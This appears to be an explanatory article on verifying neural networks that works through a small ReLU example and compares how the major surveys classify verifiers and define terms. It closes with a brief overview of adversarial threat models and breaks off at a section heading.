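# Neural network verification: what the surveys and textbooks cover, how the methods work, and how adversarial learning, certification and formal verification fit together

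## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the study of methods that prove statements about a trained network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. Developers usually judge a network by counting its errors on test examples. That count covers only those examples, whereas the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite, as Liu, Strong and colleagues note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A verifier takes the network's weights, a description of some inputs and a claim about the outputs, then tries to prove the claim for all of those inputs or find one for which it fails.

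Researchers who verify a neural network almost always prove partial properties, such as that a small change to an image leaves its label unchanged, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender. Verification of ordinary software often aims to prove functional correctness, meaning that a program computes a given mathematical function. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls this unrealistic for deep learning because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. A network can satisfy a partial property and still be useless, as with a classifier that is perfectly robust because it gives every image the same label.

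### Networks and specifications

Most of the theory concerns feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. Such a network is a chain of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to every entry. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. With two hidden layers and an input x, the computation is

z1 = ReLU(W1 x + b1), z2 = ReLU(W2 z1 + b2), f(x) = W3 z2 + b3.

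A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. A neuron is active when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

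The property to verify is that y is at most 2.5.

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) defines a specification in general as a precondition, which fixes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which every output for those inputs must meet. In the example, the precondition is the square of allowed inputs and the postcondition is y ≤ 2.5. It calls a specification local if the precondition describes the neighbourhood of one sample input, and global if it refers to no particular sample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved a global property of a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, namely that it always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Global properties give the stronger guarantee, but they are hard to write for images because a single pixel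 means nothing by itself, so most work on image classifiers is local.

Five tests of the small network all stay within the limit of 2.5. At (1, 1) the hidden values are 2 and 0, so y = 2. At (1, −1) they are 0 and 2, and at (1, 0) both are 1, so y is 2 in both cases. At (−1, 1) y is 0, and at (0.5, 0.5) it is 1. Even a thousand more tests would leave infinitely many points in the square unchecked, so the tests alone cannot rule out a point where y is 2.6. Ruling it out requires an argument from the weights. With two inputs one could at least plot the function, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, which is too many to plot.

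### Robustness as a minimisation problem

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network that correctly assigns an input x0 to class t is locally robust at x0 if it also assigns class t to every input within a stated distance ε (the perturbation radius) of x0. An input within that distance that the network misclassifies is an adversarial example. Researchers usually measure distance with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel, so the allowed inputs form a box around x0. Liu and colleagues say this norm is popular because it conveniently leads to linear constraints, as does the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

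Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, restate the question as an optimisation problem. Write s(c, x) for the score of class c at input x. For each class j other than t, define the worst-case margin

m(j) = the minimum of s(t, x) − s(j, x) over all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε.

If m(j) is positive for every j, no allowed change can raise another class's score above that of t, so the network is robust at x0. If some m(j) is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example. A classifier with ten classes therefore gives nine minimisation problems for each image.

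Finding the minimum margin exactly takes a lot of computation, but attacks and verifiers can bound it. An attack typically follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer and evaluates the margin at actual inputs. The minimum can't be higher than any margin the attack finds, so each one is an upper bound, and a negative one refutes robustness. A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all allowed inputs, typically by replacing the network with a simpler over-approximation, or relaxation. If that lower bound is positive, it proves robustness. If zero lies between the two bounds, the question stays open.

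In the small network, the margin is 2.5 − y. It is 0.5 at the test point (1, 1), so the minimum is at most 0.5. Neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 2, so y cannot exceed 4 and the margin cannot fall below −1.5. The minimum therefore lies between −1.5 and 0.5. Because that range includes zero, it doesn't show whether the property holds, and a proof needs a tighter lower bound.

Robust accuracy on a whole test set can be bracketed in the same way. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under the attacks tried, is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy counts only inputs with a proof and is a lower limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, shows how far apart such limits can be. One of its benchmarks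 starts from networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, at a radius of 2/255. For the first network, a leading verifier certified 66.04% of 10,000 test images and reached its 1,000-second limit on another 6.58%, so true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider network of the same design, the verifier certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, which gives a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wider one may be more robust.

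### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when a violation exists. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that always answers "unknown" meets it. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a violation. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property because its bounds are too loose, as the bound of 4 was above, so its failure does not mean that the network violates the property.

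Li and colleagues also distinguish deterministic from probabilistic verification. A deterministic method never certifies a non-robust input, while a probabilistic method may do so with a small probability that its user fixes in advance, such as 0.1%. That probability is over the method's own random sampling and doesn't measure how often difficult inputs occur in use.

All these guarantees concern a mathematical model of the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that solvers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, while computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, with rounding at every step. A proof about the model can therefore fail to hold for the network as it runs on a computer when an output is very close to the limit.

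To check whether a property holds for every input, a solver searches for an input that violates it. In the notation of *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it looks for an x that satisfies the precondition P(x) while f(x) violates the postcondition Q. For the small network, the query is to find x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 such that y > 2.5. The answer "sat", short for satisfiable, means that such an input exists and the property is violated. "Unsat" means that none exists, which proves the property. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) therefore describes unsat as the hoped-for result. Other authors write "safe" for unsat and "unsafe" for sat.

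The reversal causes trouble in practice because VNN-LIB, the standard language for these queries, expresses only searches, so whoever writes a specification must negate the property by hand. Someone who forgot and asked for an input with y ≤ 2.5 would get "sat" at once, with (0, 0) as the witness, and could mistake a harmless input for a violation. For a robustness query, the negation is a disjunction over the other classes, satisfied when any of them scores at least as high as the true one.

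Anyone can check a "sat" answer by running the network once on the counterexample that comes with it. An "unsat" answer has no witness of that kind, so when tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation.

### Exact verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the original proof and closed them, so the result stands.

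One half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues had proposed using the violating input itself as the certificate, but did not show that a short enough input must exist. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Once these states are fixed, every neuron computes a linear expression, and the question becomes a linear programme, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time.

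The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as any in NP, by translating 3-SAT into networks. A 3-SAT instance asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. One such neuron per clause computes the formula, and further neurons reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast exact verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly. VNN-COMP includes 100 such networks, half from satisfiable formulas and half from unsatisfiable ones, to catch verifiers that return wrong answers.

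Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation. Proving that the property holds is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard even for two-layer networks. This corresponds to the lack of a witness for "unsat", since researchers don't expect coNP-hard problems to have short certificates in general.

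ReLUs make verification difficult. Without them, a network computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that each of the usual verification questions is then a linear programme. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons. The small network has four patterns. Each of the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

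Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. They also prove that it stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that it stays NP-hard with at most four neurons per layer. Restricting the network to few inputs does not remove the difficulty either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that enumerating the network's linear regions by brute force is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard conjecture about how hard 3-SAT is to solve.

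*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy versions of all networks, where random noise is added to every weight and bias. This suggests that hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights that training would never produce. Soltanalian notes that the result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

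These results all concern the worst case. They rule out an exact method that is fast on every network, but leave open how long a particular verifier takes on a particular network. Before 2017, dedicated tools handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues reached 300 neurons because many ReLUs turned out not to matter during the search. In 2026 the best tool in VNN-COMP settled 3,164 instances in the main track. On the six image classifiers behind the timeout figures above (the two already described and four others), the leading verifier left 4.99% of 60,000 queries undecided. That rate is encouraging, but the developers had trained those networks to be easy to certify, so it is little evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way.

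An incomplete verifier avoids the worst-case running time of a complete one by sometimes returning "unknown", but the problem's hardness still limits what it can guarantee. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the true robust radius. Exact verification of a feed-forward ReLU network is decidable, unlike verification of arbitrary programs, so a complete method will eventually finish.

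### Three literatures with separate origins

Albarghouthi traces both neural networks and program verification to papers that Alan Turing wrote in 1948 and 1949, and notes that the two fields had almost no connection until very recently. So work on network failures began in several places. Adversarial machine learning developed among people who train networks, after they found that tiny changes to an image could change the label a network gave it. They treated this as a security problem, with attackers and defenders, and measured progress by accuracy under attack.

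Attackers adapted to many defences and broke them. Li and colleagues give this cycle as the motive for certified robustness, which seeks bounds that hold against every attack within the radius and training methods that improve those bounds.

Formal verification came to neural networks from software and hardware engineering, which already had solvers and program analyses. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programmes, to handle ReLUs inside a logic solver. Their main case was an aircraft controller rather than an image classifier. Researchers from this background use terms such as preconditions, postconditions and unsat, while machine-learning researchers use radii and certified accuracy. The first version of VNN-LIB was a subset of the language that logic solvers already used.

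VNN-COMP began in 2020, partly to bring these researchers together. The best tools of 2026 combine the researchers' methods. They pass linear bounds through the network on graphics processors, a technique close to those used in certified robustness, and when the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into cases, as solvers have long done.

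## The surveys and textbooks, and how they sort the same methods

The best verifiers of 2026 combine ideas from adversarial learning, certification and formal verification, but most surveys and textbooks still describe the subject from the perspective of just one of these fields. As a result, the same algorithm appears under different headings in different works, and the same word has different definitions. It helps to know who wrote each work and for what purpose.

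### Works on attacks and defences

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017; journal version 2018) review adversarial machine learning as a branch of computer security. They date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter. They wanted to correct the common belief, found in many papers, that the field began in 2014, when deep networks that misclassify slightly altered photographs first attracted wide attention. They treat deep networks as one of several kinds of classifier and changes to pixels as one kind of attack.

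The survey is organised around three rules for system designers. Knowing your adversary means modelling the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to change the data. Being proactive means simulating attacks on a trained model's inputs and on its training data before deployment. Protecting yourself means using defences that respond to past attacks or try to prevent future ones. The survey includes small worked attacks, and a web application lets readers generate their own adversarial examples.

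Biggio and Roli's survey barely covers proof. They mention formal verification in one sentence, as a promising route to reliable guarantees, alongside methods borrowed from software testing. That was reasonable in 2017, the year *Reluplex* appeared, but someone who reads only this survey will learn very little about bounds that hold against every attack.

Two textbooks, both called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, cover the same subject at greater length. The one by Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Murat Kantarcioglu (2018) separates attacks on a trained model's decisions from attacks that poison its training data. The one by Anthony Joseph, Blaine Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein and Doug Tygar (2019) draws on its authors' early work on spam filters and on detectors of unusual network traffic. Biggio and Roli count that work among the first poisoning attacks.

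The usual reference for current vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last three match Biggio and Roli's model of the attacker, so their framework has dated less than their examples. The 2025 edition also covers generative models, which the 2017 survey could not. It defines terms and describes mitigations but does not compare verifiers.

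### Works on safety

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) starts from how industries such as aviation approve products. It reviews 202 papers, most of them published after 2017, and summarises trust as "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". Certification takes place before deployment, when a manufacturer shows an authority that the product meets its requirements. Explanation comes after deployment, whenever the product does something unexpected.

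Verification and testing both count as certification in this scheme. Attacks and defences have a long chapter of their own, but Huang and colleagues don't accept them as means of certification, because they provide no clear evidence of assurance. They sort verification methods by the guarantee that each gives:

- an exact answer on whether the property holds;
- a bound on one side of a quantity;
- a lower and an upper bound that converge;
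- a statistical estimate with a stated error.

Huang and colleagues give testing nearly as much room as verification. Much of their testing chapter concerns coverage criteria, which measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. They suggest that high coverage means a lower chance of undetected bugs, but present this as an intuition rather than a result.

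The survey's account of scale is out of date. In 2018 it reported that verifiers either handled small networks or computed approximations that converge. By 2025, Singh and colleagues were describing analyses of networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers. Those analyses are incomplete, so they don't show that exact verification works at that size. Xiaowei Huang and Wenjie Ruan, who co-wrote the survey, later wrote the textbook *Machine Learning Safety* (2023) with Gaojie Jin. It covers much of the same material for students, along with simpler models such as decision trees.

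*Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers whole systems, such as an aircraft together with its controller and the traffic around it. (The Katz here is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on *Reluplex*.) Three of the book's four authors had already helped write *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which sorts black-box methods by whether they find any failure, find the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure. The textbook adds reachability analysis, explanation and the monitoring of systems in use. Its chapters on probability address how often a system will fail in operation, which a proof of local robustness doesn't show. The book is free as a PDF, and a talk at JuliaCon (2025) applied its methods to aircraft collision avoidance in notebooks written in the programming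 language Julia.

In February 2026, Newcomb and Ochoa of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University published *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a systematic review that also covers systems in use. They searched four digital libraries for work from 2020 to June 2025, found 916 papers and kept 46, which they sorted into eight categories. Three of these (reachability, logic solvers and integer programming) match the main families in the verification surveys. Most of the others concern systems that act over time. For example, runtime verification checks a system while it operates, and shielding blocks a controller's unsafe actions.

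Newcomb and Ochoa report that the number of articles stayed steady over the period, but this is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Their search required terms such as "safety-critical" and "testing", and they excluded papers on cybersecurity. The four libraries they searched also do not hold the proceedings of machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, where much of the work on certified robustness appears. The review is a better guide to applications in control and transport than to the algorithms.

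### Works on verification

The most detailed comparison of early verifiers is the survey by Liu and colleagues, which first appeared in 2019 and became a book in 2021. Two of those colleagues, Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on *Reluplex*. The survey describes 18 methods in one notation and compares them on benchmark problems. The group also rewrote every method in Julia as teaching code, so a reader can follow each algorithm line by line.

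The Julia teaching code doesn't always behave like the original tool. The original DLV, for example, was complete but sound only under an assumption about its search, while the version by Liu and colleagues is sound but incomplete. A poor result for the Julia code is therefore limited evidence against the original tool. *ModelVerification.jl* (2024) is a later toolbox, also written in Julia.

Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude testing, recurrent networks, networks inside a control loop, training, and the effects of floating-point arithmetic. Most of the 18 methods they explain in full date from 2018 or earlier, although they updated the text in October 2020 and added newer tools to its lists.

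Albarghouthi wrote the first textbook (2021) after teaching a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The book assumes no background in deep learning or verification. It begins with networks and their properties, then covers logic solvers up to *Reluplex*, then methods that pass whole sets of inputs through a network. A late chapter covers the use of those sets in training. The parts on solvers and sets are independent, so a reader can skip either. The book has no chapter on branch and bound or randomised smoothing. Albarghouthi refers readers who want a full survey to Liu and colleagues.

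Three reviews approach the subject from formal methods, the study of mathematical proofs about software and hardware. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains what these methods achieve for ordinary software, then uses that as the standard for machine learning. It covers support vector machines and ensembles of decision trees as well as neural networks. It also covers data preparation and training, which it describes as critical but often neglected.

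*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) covers only robustness in fully connected networks with three common activation functions, but it classifies the methods more finely. It describes each of 39 works by the property it checks, the problem it reduces the network to, and the strategy it uses to solve that problem. It illustrates the techniques on a small example network. Meng, Bai and colleagues wrote it partly because Liu and colleagues did not cover progress made since 2019.

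*A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) covers papers from ten years of well-known formal verification conferences. It gives abstraction as much weight as verification. Abstraction simplifies networks so that verifiers can handle larger ones. Selecting papers by venue makes the review a good record of one research community, but leaves out work that appeared only at machine-learning conferences.

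Li and colleagues wrote their survey of certified robustness for that other community. First posted in 2020 and revised up to 2023, it covers both proofs about trained networks and training methods that make proofs easier. They tested more than 20 approaches and released the code as a single toolbox. They consider only attacks on the inputs of a trained classifier, so they leave out poisoned training data and properties such as those of the collision-avoidance system.

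Singh and colleagues base their 2025 monograph on abstract interpretation, a technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. They use it to check single predictions, to check properties that relate several runs of a network, and to reuse a proof when the network changes slightly. They also apply it to training, explanations of a network's predictions, and programs that compute derivatives. All their verifiers need access to the network's weights, so they cannot be used on models that a company offers only as a service.

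They argue that verification is undecidable in general because the verification of arbitrary programs is. This argument needs more support, since verification can still be decidable for a restricted class of programs, as it is for feed-forward ReLU networks. In lecture notes from 2026, Bollig draws the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases more precisely. For feed-forward ReLU networks, Bollig defines a logic for writing properties and proves that the underlying arithmetic is decidable. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, even whether the network accepts any input is undecidable. The notes end with attention and transformers. Bollig does not try to give the fastest algorithms, and the notes do not help with choosing a tool.

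### Three ways to classify a verifier

Liu and colleagues sort methods by the mathematics they use. For the small network from the previous section, where y should never exceed 2.5, a reachability method computes a range that contains every possible y, then checks whether the range stays within the limit. An optimisation method writes the network as constraints and looks for the largest y. A search method divides the square of inputs, or the active and inactive states of the ReLUs, into cases and looks for a violation in each one.

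Search usually needs reachability or optimisation to determine which cases to discard. Liu and colleagues therefore use five categories: search with reachability, search with optimisation, reachability alone, primal optimisation and dual optimisation. A primal method works on the original problem, while a dual method works on a related one whose solutions give valid bounds on the original.

Li and colleagues sort methods first by what their answers guarantee, starting with whether a method is complete and then whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. They next sort by the kind of network a method accepts, and finally by technique. At the time, they knew of no method that was both complete and probabilistic.

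Albarghouthi divides the methods into two groups. Constraint-based methods turn the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it. Abstraction-based methods push a set of inputs through the network and check the set that comes out. Albarghouthi adds that the literature also calls them "complete" and "approximate" verification, respectively.

That last pairing helps beginners but has exceptions, some of which appear in the survey by Liu and colleagues. The ILP method writes the network as linear constraints but is incomplete because it covers only one linear piece of the network. ExactReach passes sets through the layers without approximating them and is complete. The leading tools of 2026 fit the pairing even less well because they combine bounds with case splitting.

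Liu and colleagues' categories don't separate complete methods from incomplete ones either. Their reachability group contains ExactReach, which is complete, and AI2, which is not. Their primal optimisation group contains MIPVerify, a complete method that uses integer programming, and ILP, which is incomplete. A reader therefore can't tell from a method's technique how to interpret its failure to find a proof.

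The table places six methods in five schemes. Where a work has no place for a method, the cell says so.

| Method | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Albarghouthi | Huang and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex: a linear-programming algorithm extended to handle ReLUs | Search and optimisation | Complete, deterministic | Constraint-based | Verification, exact guarantee | Logic or linear-programming encoding |
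| Branch and bound: splits the problem into cases and bounds each | Search and optimisation | Complete, deterministic | No chapter | Verification, exact guarantee | Integer-programming encoding |
| Linear bound propagation: passes linear bounds through the layers | Reachability, or search and reachability | Incomplete, deterministic | Abstraction-based | Verification, one-sided guarantee | Layerwise propagation, or abstract interpretation |
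| Randomised smoothing: takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input | No category | Incomplete, probabilistic | No chapter | No entry; closest to a statistical guarantee | No category |
| Gradient attack: follows the gradient towards a wrong answer | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme; estimates robustness from above | Outside the scheme | Attack, not certification | Outside the scheme |
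| Neuron coverage: measures the share of neurons that tests activate | Excluded as testing | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme | Testing, a form of certification | Outside the scheme |

Reluplex has a clear place in every column, while the place of linear bound propagation is the least settled, partly for historical reasons. Fast-Lin, an early version, computes bounds layer by layer, which looks like reachability. Liu and colleagues list it under search because it also runs a binary search for the largest radius it can certify. They place ERAN, a toolset from the abstract-interpretation community that uses similar bounds, under reachability alone.

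Meng and colleagues likewise separate two closely related methods. They file CROWN, which came from machine learning, under layerwise propagation, and DeepPoly, which came from program analysis, under abstract interpretation. Li and colleagues put both methods into one class and report that its bounds are exactly as tight as those of the dual methods if the two classes start from the same bounds on the hidden neurons. Liu and colleagues note that Fast-Lin and ConvDual, a dual method, use the same relaxation of the ReLU, although they put the two in different categories.

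These headings often reflect how a method's inventors derived it, and two methods under different headings may compute nearly the same thing. The 2025 monograph treats verifiers of this kind within a single framework. Its authors include Gagandeep Singh, who led the work on DeepPoly, and Huan Zhang, who led the work on CROWN.

The two surveys also use the term "branch and bound" differently. Liu and colleagues use its abbreviation, BaB, for one particular method, which they list under search and optimisation. ReluVal also splits the input range repeatedly and bounds each part, but they list it under search and reachability because it obtains its bounds from intervals. Li and colleagues treat branch and bound as a broad family and cite more than a dozen references for it.

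Of these five works, only the survey by Li and colleagues has a category that fits randomised smoothing. It lists the method under a separate kind of network because the guarantee applies to the classifier that takes the vote, not to the original network inside it, which may still change its answer within the certified radius.

Attacks and coverage are missing from most of the table because neither proves anything about all inputs. Li and colleagues note that an attack guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists would be a complete verifier, but gradient attacks have no such guarantee. Coverage has no comparable link to verification, since tests can activate every neuron and still miss an input that violates the property.

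### Words that change meaning

The most serious conflict in terminology is over the word "complete". Under the definition in the previous section, which matches Li and colleagues' definition, every complete verifier is also sound. Meng and colleagues use the word as it is used in logic, where soundness and completeness are independent. A verifier that is complete by their definition never rejects a safe network, but it may accept an unsafe one.

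The difference is large in practice. A program could run the five tests from the previous section on the small network and answer "safe" unless one fails. It would never raise a false alarm, so it would be complete in the sense of Meng and colleagues. But it would not be sound, and Li and colleagues would not count it as verification. A buyer told only that a tool is "complete" should ask which definition applies.

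Liu and colleagues treat termination as separate from completeness. They call a solver complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist, but they guarantee a correct answer every time only if the solver also terminates. Other authors include termination in the definition of completeness.

The answer "violated" can also mislead. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, an incomplete solver may return it when its over-approximation of the outputs extends beyond the limit. With the loose bound of 4 from the previous section, such a solver could report that the small network violates its limit of 2.5 without having found an input whose output exceeds it.

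"False positive" has opposite meanings in different surveys. For Li and colleagues, a positive result certifies that an input is robust, so a false positive is a certificate for an input that is not robust. Meng and colleagues first treat a detected violation as the positive result, so a false positive is a harmless false alarm, but they reverse this usage later in the same chapter. "Missed violation" and "false alarm", which they also use, are safer terms.

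Security researchers use "sound" more loosely. Biggio and Roli call a defence "theoretically-sound" to mean that it rests on a well-founded theory. Verification researchers use the word strictly, for a method that never wrongly declares an input safe, but the guarantee usually covers only real-number arithmetic. Meng and colleagues found only a few papers that accounted for floating-point rounding, and they left rounding out of their own classification.

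For example, Liu and colleagues assume that an activation function never decreases, which lets them find its range over an interval from the two endpoints alone. SoftSign, a smooth activation function, meets this condition in exact arithmetic, but its ordinary 32-bit implementation does not, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). The largest value could then occur between the endpoints, where a proof that relies on the endpoints would miss it.

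Huang and colleagues use "certification" in the aviation sense, which involves an authority such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, a list of requirements and a body of evidence that may include tests. In the machine learning sense used by Li and colleagues, a certificate is a lower bound on robustness around one input. A network with high certified accuracy has only this second kind of certificate. A regulator could consider such certificates as part of the evidence, but they don't mean that a regulator has approved the network.

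The meaning of "verification" varies just as widely. Albarghouthi uses it to mean proof. Huang and colleagues also accept statistical guarantees when a mathematical proof is too hard to obtain, and Newcomb and Ochoa include methods that monitor a system as it runs. Biggio and Roli list "decision verification" among their defences, in which experts check a classifier's decisions against the training data and the correct labels. The meaning of "validation" varies too. Liu and colleagues use it for ordinary evaluation on many inputs, while Kochenderfer and colleagues use it for a whole field that includes proof.

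Whether an attack gives an upper or a lower bound on damage depends on what it is compared with. Biggio and Roli write that attacks by someone with full knowledge of a system give an upper bound on the damage it may suffer, by comparison with weaker attackers, who should do less harm. Compared with all possible attacks, however, an attack that someone has actually run gives only a lower bound on the worst damage. Biggio and Roli also suggest that curves of accuracy against attack strength can assure a designer that performance will not drop by more than a given amount. Those curves come from simulated attacks, so in formal verification they would count as estimates rather than guarantees.

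The term "targeted attack" has two definitions. Li and colleagues use the common one, an attack that aims for a particular wrong label. Biggio and Roli call that an "error-specific" attack and use "targeted" for an attack on particular samples or users. They explain the difference in a footnote because they expected confusion.

Huang and colleagues explain local robustness correctly in words, but their formula puts the terms in the wrong order. In their explanation, a network is locally robust if one label has the highest score for every input in the region. The formula requires only that, for every input, some label has the highest score, which is true of any network. Anyone using the formula in a tool would need to put the choice of label before "for every input".

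The meaning of "reachability" differs more subtly. Liu and colleagues require only that the reachable set lie inside the set of allowed outputs. Huang and colleagues define the verification of output reachability as testing whether the two sets are equal, so every allowed output must also be reachable. They call the weaker containment test verification of the "interval property", even though the set need not be an interval.

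### Which work suits which reader

Albarghouthi's book is a good starting point for a programmer or student new to both subjects, because it is self-contained and explains each algorithm slowly. Someone who learns best from code can go on to the book by Liu and colleagues, who intended it both as a tutorial and as a benchmark for new algorithms. Its descriptions of the methods are still useful, although its comparison is old.

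Of these works, the survey by Li and colleagues uses the vocabulary closest to that of machine-learning researchers. It is also the best starting point for anyone who wants smoothing, deterministic proofs and certified training in one classification. Singh and colleagues go deeper into the design of bounds, so their work is better for someone who plans to build a verifier. Bollig's work suits readers who are comfortable with logic and automata and want to know what any algorithm could decide.

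A security team can learn how to think about an attacker from Biggio and Roli, and find current names for the attacks in the NIST taxonomy. Neither will help the team prove that a model resists those attacks. Engineers assembling a safety case can take the overall structure from Huang and colleagues, but will need to look elsewhere for the state of the art. If the network controls a vehicle or an aircraft, *Algorithms for Validation* fits their problem better than any book about single networks. Newcomb and Ochoa list recent applications.

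Urban and Miné's survey is useful to specialists in formal methods because it makes the comparison with ordinary software and covers models other than neural networks. The survey by Meng and colleagues is more useful for understanding how a particular robustness method works, and the one by Kanav and colleagues for finding papers from the verification conferences.

These works offer limited help to a practitioner who needs a tool for an existing network. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* attributes the difficulty of choosing one to differences in the size, layers and activation functions of networks and in the techniques verifiers use. Recent competition results on similar networks are a better guide, followed by a trial on the network itself.

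## Adversarial machine learning: attacks, threat models and defences

A proof that a network is robust has to specify the inputs it covers. Researchers in adversarial machine learning derive that set from a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and at what stage. A robust accuracy figure means little without its threat model, because a network that resists one kind of attacker may fail against another.

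### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have against predictive systems such as classifiers. The attacker may want to stop other people from getting reliable service (an availability breakdown), make the system give wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing (an integrity violation), or extract information about the training data or the model (a privacy compromise). For generative models, they add misuse, which means getting around restrictions on harmful outputs.

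An attacker's options depend on their access. They may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the finished model, or they may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The table shows how these categories combine in some common attacks, and whether a proof of local robustness helps against each.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Access needed | Does a robustness proof cover it? |
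|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: change an input so that the model misclassifies it | Deployment | Integrity | Inputs, or queries alone | Yes, if the change stays within the radius |
| Data poisoning: corrupt the training set | Training | Availability or integrity | Training data | No |
| Backdoor: teach the model to react to a hidden trigger | Both | Integrity | Training data and inputs | Only if adding the trigger stays within the radius |
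| Energy-latency attack: slow the system down | Deployment | Availability | Queries | No |
| Membership inference: find out whether a record was in the training set | Deployment | Privacy | Queries | No |

Neural network verification mostly addresses evasion, and usually only evasion within a norm ball, the set of inputs within a distance ε of a given one. A typical backdoor trigger is a small patch that changes a few pixels a lot, so an input containing it lies far outside a small ℓ∞ ball. Some proofs cover poisoning too. One method that Vassilev and colleagues describe splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. Each poisoned example can corrupt only one model, so a few poisoned examples cannot change the outcome of a vote with a wide margin.

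The attacker's knowledge matters less for verification than for ordinary defences. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries. A proof covers both because it applies to the inputs however they were found. Without a proof, keeping the system secret gives weak protection, because black-box attackers can estimate gradients from the scores the model returns, or build their attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

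### Projected gradient descent

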